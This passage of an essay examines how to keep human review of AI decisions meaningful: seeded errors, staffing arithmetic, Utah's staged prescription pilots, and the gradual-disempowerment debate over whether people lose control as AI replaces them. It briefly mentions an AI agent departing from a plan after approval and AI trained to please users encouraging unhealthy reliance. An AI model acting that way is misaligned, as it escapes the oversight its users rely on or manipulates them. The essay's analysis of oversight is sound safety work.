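Reviewers may not use the evidence available to them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. An insurer could measure how often officers open the surgeon's letter before refusing an expensive operation. A rate near zero would strongly suggest that they were not reviewing cases carefully, although a high rate might only mean that they had learned to click on the letter without reading it.

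### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people to approve fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code's users rejected whole plans far more often than single steps, though this doesn't show that they found more of the errors.

Several designs keep the user in control without requiring approval for every step. The user can set limits in advance on what the agent may do without asking. The agent can complete a unit of work and present all the changes together. Automatic checks can handle whatever needs no judgment, such as whether a claim form has a valid policy number. The agent then stops for permission only before an important step, such as sending a payment.

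Grouping cases can reveal errors that no single case would. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 40 claims because it misreads a clause about emergency surgery. An officer who sees one of these refusals among 50 unrelated files may accept it. If the software instead shows her all 40 together, she might notice that every one concerns an emergency. Changing the rule would then correct all 40 and give her more control over the outcome than signing each refusal individually.

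Approving a batch or a whole plan at once hides details. A customer with an unusual back injury is easy to overlook in a group of 40, and an agent may depart from a plan after the user has approved it. A batch can also be so large that reviewing it is no easier than reviewing each step. Plan approval therefore needs some check on the result and a separate approval for any irreversible step.

### Time, staffing and protection from blame

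None of this works if reviewers have no time. The number of officers an insurer needs is easy to calculate:

officers needed = files per day × minutes per file / minutes in a working day

Using the earlier figures of 240 files a day, 20 minutes per file and an eight-hour day, an insurer needs ten reviewers. An insurer that employs fewer has chosen to leave some files unchecked, even if its policy requires a human to review them all. It also has to decide whether to refuse or pay the claims that nobody reviews.

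Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, testers refused fewer of the commands later in a session, which gives this advice some support. Managers could also look for reviewers whose time per case drops while their approval rate stays the same. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. The measure would also stop working once reviewers learned to leave files open without reading them.

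A reviewer with enough time may still avoid overriding the AI because she expects to be blamed for it. Her employer could promise not to punish honest overrides, as the Platform Work Directive requires for some staff. Requiring a written reason only for overrides can also discourage them, because approving is then quicker. The employer could instead ask for a short reason on a random tenth of all decisions, so that neither choice takes more work on average.

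Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not benefit from approving the output she checks. For example, a claims officer whose bonus depends on refusals is a poor check on software that refuses claims. Evidence for these protections is mostly indirect, because researchers have more often shown that workload and incentives affect scrutiny than tested whether a particular employment policy restores it. The protections may also encourage some careless overrides, though an insurer can find those by auditing a sample.

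### Appeals, audits and reversible actions

An appeal can catch a mistake even if the reviewer has stopped paying attention, because it brings in the customer, who is most likely to know what the software missed. A refusal letter should list the facts behind the decision, so that the customer can see, for example, that the surgeon's second letter is missing. Someone who did not sign the refusal should hear the appeal. If it succeeds, the people who maintain the software need to know, because the same mistake may affect customers who did not object.

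Sampled audits also cover those customers. An expert re-decides a random sample of finished cases from the original documents, ideally without knowing what the software or the officer decided. Audits can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, but they are slow and expensive when errors are rare.

The results need to reach someone who can act on them. Gaube and colleagues describe people who correct single cases, people who improve the system over time, and a third group that enforces laws and contracts. Their example of this third group is a hospital compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained based on patients' reports.

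Limits and kill switches can contain harm that software can measure, as they do in trading. When software can't measure the harm, an organisation may be able to keep decisions reversible for a while. An insurer could hold each refusal for seven days before it takes effect. A programming agent could work on a copy of the files and replace the originals only after approval. People can then review a decision after it is made and still prevent the harm. However, delay can itself harm a customer waiting for an operation, and some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a confidential letter to the wrong address.

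### Planting known errors

An organisation that relies on reviewers needs to know how many mistakes they catch. Airports measure this for baggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to one of them. She presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software then alerts her if she has found or missed a fictional one. This gives the airport a record of how many known threats screeners find. Screeners also see far more threats than passengers bring, which may keep them alert.

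The fictional bomb is a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real cases. Anthropic's dangerous commands and the breast scans that Evans and colleagues inserted worked the same way.

Suppose the insurer plants 60 wrong drafts among 6,000 real ones, and its officers catch 8:

8 / 60 = 13%

With only 60 planted errors, chance matters a good deal, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 24%. Suppose an audit has also found that 2% of the software's real drafts are wrong. That makes 120 real errors in the 6,000 drafts. If the officers catch them at the same rate, the number that get through is:

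120 × (1 − 8/60) = 104

Allowing for chance in the detection rate, the figure could be from about 91 to 112. Across that range, most wrong drafts reach customers with an officer's signature.

The override rate would not have revealed this. Consider two teams that each reject 180 of the 6,000 real drafts, so that both have an override rate of 3%:

| Team | Real errors caught | Correct drafts rejected | Real errors that pass |
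|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Second | 16 | 164 | 104 |

The first team catches 83% of the errors and the second catches 13%. The insurer has to know which drafts were wrong to tell the teams apart, and it knows this in advance if it plants errors in the drafts deliberately.

If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the estimate will make officers look better than they are. The best source is probably real mistakes that came to light through appeals and audits, with the names and dates changed. Sixty extra errors also raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 3%, so officers may become slightly more alert than usual. If the software were wrong only once in 1,000 drafts, the same 60 would multiply the number of errors by eleven, and the results would be a poorer guide to ordinary work. Planted errors also can't measure how well people catch a kind of mistake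 that nobody has thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. That seems reasonable for a team but risky for one person. If ten officers share the 60 errors, each sees six. An officer who catches 13% of errors on average has a 42% chance of catching none of her six, so missing all six is weak evidence that she is worse than her colleagues. The insurer would need many more seeded errors to judge individuals, and staff who expect punishment may focus on guessing which files are fake.

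Seeded errors also take up working time. Sixty files at 20 minutes each take 20 hours to review properly. The insurer must also make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a customer.

### Practice without the system

Reviewers also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves. In January 2013, after finding that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage manual flying in suitable conditions.

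A 2014 experiment suggests that people should practise the mental parts of a task as well as the controls. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even though they seldom used these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true elsewhere, an officer may remember how to use the payment screen long after she has lost the ability to spot a suspicious letter.

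Doctors may lose skill quickly after they start using AI. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

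In the earlier example, leaving 5% of claims entirely to officers caused 6.5 more errors per 1,000. Judging first gives officers practice with fewer added errors. The officer decides those files on her own, then sees the software's answer and can change her decision before it affects the customer. She gets feedback, and the insurer gets independent decisions to compare with the software's. With 240 files a day, 5% is 12 files, or four hours of work.

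Practicing on old cases with known outcomes is safer still, and those cases can include rare problems. Researchers don't yet know how much practice is enough, and the amount probably varies with the job. Practice does little for someone who never had the skill, so a new officer would need to learn by deciding cases without the software before she reviewed its work.

### Utah's staged pilot

In October 2026, the American state of Utah began testing a way to reduce human review gradually. Its pilot lets an app from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a list of approved treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it offers only treatments that patients put on their skin, and excludes severe acne. The limits on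 what it can choose remain in force at every stage, but the role of physicians changes:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| After that | Review a sample |

Physicians therefore start in the loop and end up over it. The reports differ on how often physicians review cases in the later stages. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's blog post, describes at least weekly reviews in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. It adds that a physician will review every case with a side effect and that patients can message a physician at any time for free.

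The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. These conditions make the pilot more cautious than a fixed timetable would, but they rest on small numbers. If no serious harm occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about:

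3 / n

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 100 patients, it is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%, or one patient in 167. For creams that doctors have prescribed for decades, other evidence makes such a high rate unlikely. For a riskier drug, 500 patients without serious harm would not be very reassuring.

Another weakness of the 95% target is that physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may agree with it because of automation bias. The company says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but this bias may have raised that figure. In the first stage, two physicians review each prescription independently of each other, though apparently not of the AI. If they wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's, their agreement would be better evidence that the AI was right.

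The state has also tried to hold the company responsible for the AI's mistakes. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement is not a state endorsement of the product. But Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

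Utah had already taken a similar approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, says the first 250 renewals in each class of drug need a physician's approval. The difference matters because reviewing 250 patients with high blood pressure would show little about how the AI handles antidepressants.

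Reviewers in Doctronic's pilot also assess the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a clinician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. A simple agreement rate would count a slightly different dose and a dangerous drug interaction equally. These precautions did not satisfy the state's medical licensing board, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter objecting to the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

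### When should oversight tighten again?

The reported conditions for Nolla's pilot cover when physicians may do less. An organisation also needs to decide in advance when they must do more, because it will have grown used to the savings by the time the need arises. In its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies how they would return to an earlier stage if their indicators worsened or someone came to harm.

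A serious injury is the clearest reason to return to full review, but it comes too late for the person injured. A rise in disagreements may come sooner. Suppose physicians check a random sample of 50 of the AI's prescriptions each month and normally disagree with 4%, or two. If they returned to full review whenever they disagreed with six or more, chance alone would trigger it in about 1.4% of months, or about once every six years. But if the true rate tripled to 12%, this rule would catch the increase in only 56% of months. A lower threshold or a larger sample would catch it faster, but would mean more false alarms or more work.

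Closer review should resume after certain changes, without waiting for any figures to get worse. One such change is a new version of the model, which may behave differently from the one physicians tested. Others are a new class of drug, a change in medical guidelines or a different group of patients. For example, results from 500 healthy young adults would not justify light review for pregnant women.

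The checks can also deteriorate. If physicians read their samples carelessly, they will disagree with the AI less often, and it will appear to improve. Planting known errors in the samples can help show whether this is happening. If physicians catch most of the planted errors and still find few real ones, the system is probably working well. If they miss the planted errors, their low rate of disagreement is little evidence that the AI is accurate, and the pilot should go back a stage until someone has fixed the review.

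It would make sense for checks to tighten automatically and loosen only with permission. The company gains from lighter review, and if a person has to approve every return to stricter checks, the company can argue that the latest bad result was a fluke. Automatic tightening will sometimes be unnecessary, but a few weeks of extra review are better than a few months of unnoticed errors, at least where the harm could be serious.

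Stricter review also requires enough reviewers. Two physicians could easily go back to checking 500 patients. If the service had grown to 50,000 patients and each check took two minutes, one round of checks would take almost 1,700 hours. A company without enough physicians could tighten review only by suspending the service. People can wait for acne cream, but a patient who depends on the AI to renew a heart drug might run out. The company could avoid this by growing no faster than its reserve of reviewers, though it would lose some of the savings that made automation attractive.

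The state also needs reviewers, and Utah has asked outside experts to help it evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Its written permission is a real check on a company only if officials have time to examine the evidence and if some of that evidence comes from outside the company.

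## Will competition leave room for human control?

A company that grows only as fast as it can add human reviewers may lose customers to one that does without them. If enough organisations drop human review to keep up, people could lose influence over much more than individual decisions.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power. According to the paper, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also exert control deliberately, for example by voting or joining a boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more, and that we overlook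 it because it has always been there.

They then suppose that AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all cognitive work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI could take over that work too. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages and social security contributions also make people more expensive to employ, but don't apply to software.

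Competition pushes organisations to hand over decisions as well as tasks. A company that insists on strict human oversight is slower, so it loses business to companies that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. People and firms also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the handover harder to reverse.

Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could ignore its citizens with few consequences, and an automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would make people better off, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The outcomes range from milder ones, in which people are rich but have little say, to the worst, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land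 and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing over decisions does not by itself make people permanently powerless. They may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Evidence that people are handing over decisions is therefore not enough to show that they will lose control permanently.

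### AI laboratories as an early case

The companies that build AI provide some of the clearest evidence that it can take over skilled work. According to an October 2026 report by Infobae, Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a separate post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is less reliable than a count of code because it is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

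Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to build and review the result instead of writing code line by line. This fits the view that control is moving to a higher level, but the volume of code limits how closely they can review it. Suppose an engineer spent ten minutes a day checking code in 2024. To check 45 times as much with the same care, she would need seven and a half hours a day. Automated tests can save much of that time. How much control she has depends on whether she reads the parts that matter, and Anthropic's figures do not measure that.

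### When does human review pay for itself?

Human review puts a company at a disadvantage only if it costs more than it saves. Let r be the cost of reviewing one case, p the share of cases the software gets wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and L the company's own loss from each error that gets through. Ignoring any correct decisions that reviewers spoil, review pays when:

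r < p × d × L

Suppose an officer's review of a draft costs the insurer $20, and the software gets 2% of drafts wrong. If officers catch 13% of the errors, review pays only if each error would cost the insurer more than about $7,700. If they catch 83%, the threshold is about $1,200. Careful review therefore survives competition more easily than rubber-stamping. But if the software's error rate falls to 0.1%, even careful review pays only if an error would cost more than about $24,000.

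The law can change how much a wrongful refusal costs the insurer. If customers bear the whole loss, the insurer has no financial reason to look for errors. If courts make the insurer compensate them, it may save money by checking.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict oversight will fall behind, which will probably hold in some industries and not others. It already fits trading, where speed wins business and firms have largely stopped approving individual orders.

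### Would institutions stop responding to people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions will respond less to people they don't need. As evidence, they point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a state needs its citizens can outlast that need. Retired people in democracies also have plenty of political influence, although most no longer work. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials,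 and retired people live among workers whom the state still needs. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone, so what would happen then is untested.

Some economic figures fit the argument. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that workers had received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. By a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible cause, and a smaller share of income does not show that workers have lost political influence.

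### The case for a slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, expect people to stay in control. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products and users have to change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. In the world they describe, people and organisations hold most of the control, and more and more of people's work consists of controlling AI.

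*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that laws and professional duties will slow the handover of decisions. It says malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. In the inequality above, liability raises L.

Some evidence supports them. The British magazine Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. The clinic still had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. AI use at work is also spreading gradually. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

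However, these figures show that people still have jobs, which doesn't mean they have real authority. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists got most images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that millions of people will work at controlling AI, many of them could still be approving whatever it proposes.

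### How the two camps answer each other

Narayanan and Kapoor's main public debate has been with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI, such as regulation and the need to learn from real-world use. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends their framework only until some break with past progress occurs.

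The two sides also wrote a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that the AI of the time should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything as well as the best people would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. None of them expected such AI before 2029, and they thought AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own by then.

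Part of that forecast is already out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. In November, the AI Futures Project said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) distinguish tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with Anthropic's 26% estimate, because humans supervised Claude in that case. It suggests that people were still contributing something important in mid-2026.

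In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) more directly challenges the idea that people will work as AI's controllers, and sees no reason why AI could not learn to manage other AI systems. Companies could pay managers to record their work and train AI on the recordings. The law could still reserve some decisions for people, but that would protect only their formal authority.

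Slow adoption would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which doesn't depend on AI improving suddenly. A loss of control that took 50 years could still be permanent. Slower change would give people more time to respond, but that time would help only if they kept the skills and political power to use it.

### Will people keep the skills to supervise?

A Polish colonoscopy study is often cited as evidence that AI erodes professional skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and found that their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

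Other changes could explain the drop in detection. The study included 1,382 examinations from the three months after AI was introduced, up from 795 in the three months before, so the doctors may have been busier. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the later examinations that used AI, which was also below the original rate without it. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so the patients or the workload may have changed. Or the doctors may have lost more skill than the AI's help could make up for. Researchers could check by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it.

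People can lose a skill without losing control. Few sailors can now navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation lets them go where they want. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided, however, will struggle to notice when the AI misses them.

Future supervisors also need jobs in which to learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but the total number of jobs had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job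 market may partly explain the decline.

Even a small fall in junior hiring could cause a shortage of senior staff years later. Suppose an insurer hires ten junior officers a year, who become senior after ten years and retire after thirty. It has 200 senior officers. If it starts hiring eight a year, it will still have 200 after ten years, but only 160 after thirty. If it waits for the shortage to appear before hiring more juniors, they will take another ten years to become senior. AI might need fewer supervisors by then, or the remaining juniors might learn faster with its help. But every company has a reason to train too few people, because it saves money and can hope to hire people its competitors have trained.

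### Giving up judgment in conversation

People can also hand over decisions voluntarily. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, let AI make their moral judgments or let it decide how to act on matters of personal value. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Risks were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

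Some users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and appeared to send them nearly word for word, sometimes following its instructions on when to send them. Some people later regretted sending messages that AI had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what people did after a conversation. They also studied consumer chats, so the results provide little evidence about professionals who approve an AI's work. Asking for advice isn't necessarily a loss of control, since someone may follow advice that fits her own values.

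Competition could still make the problem worse. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe signs, so a company that trains its AI to please users, or fears losing them to a competitor, has a reason to encourage the behaviour. Among conversations on which users gave feedback, the share with such signs appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed.

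### When slower human control survives

The airline industry shows that human control can survive strong competition even when it is expensive. American and European rules require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Airlines could save money by using one, but those with two can't lose passengers to a one-pilot competitor because regulators wouldn't let that competitor fly. In 2025, after studying proposals to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show this would be as safe as current practice.

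The rule works partly because it is easy to enforce. Inspectors can count the pilots, and foreign airlines have to comply if they want to land. But the rule lasts only as long as regulators think the second pilot is necessary. Many airliners once had a flight engineer as well. In 1981, an American presidential task force found that two people could safely fly the new generation of aircraft, and the engineer's job gradually disappeared.

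Rules that bind every competitor can also fail if they are badly written. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) lists the American Steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among regulations that failed to prevent harm. The 1838 act required boiler inspections without specifying how to test the boilers. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke gives more credit to the 1852 act, which required pressure tests and licences for engineers and pilots.

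Companies often predict that such rules will ruin them. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) argues that compliance usually costs less than companies claim, and notes that carmakers survived seat belt requirements and drug companies survived stricter American rules in the 1960s. Both examples are industries that did well, so they don't show that every rule is affordable. Kapoor and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, citing resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. A rule that protects human control can lead to more deaths if the human is worse at the job.

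Counting pilots is much easier than checking whether a claims officer has thought about a refusal. A law requiring a person to sign each refusal would stop insurers from gaining an advantage by removing the officer, but they could still gain one by giving her less time. A rule that officers must catch a minimum share of errors planted in their cases would be harder to evade, if someone outside the company planted them. Every insurer would then have to pay for enough time and training to meet that minimum.

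Governments competing with each other have no regulator above them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to a Voice of America report that month, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because an inspector who found an officer at every console would still not know whether the officers could refuse what the software proposed.
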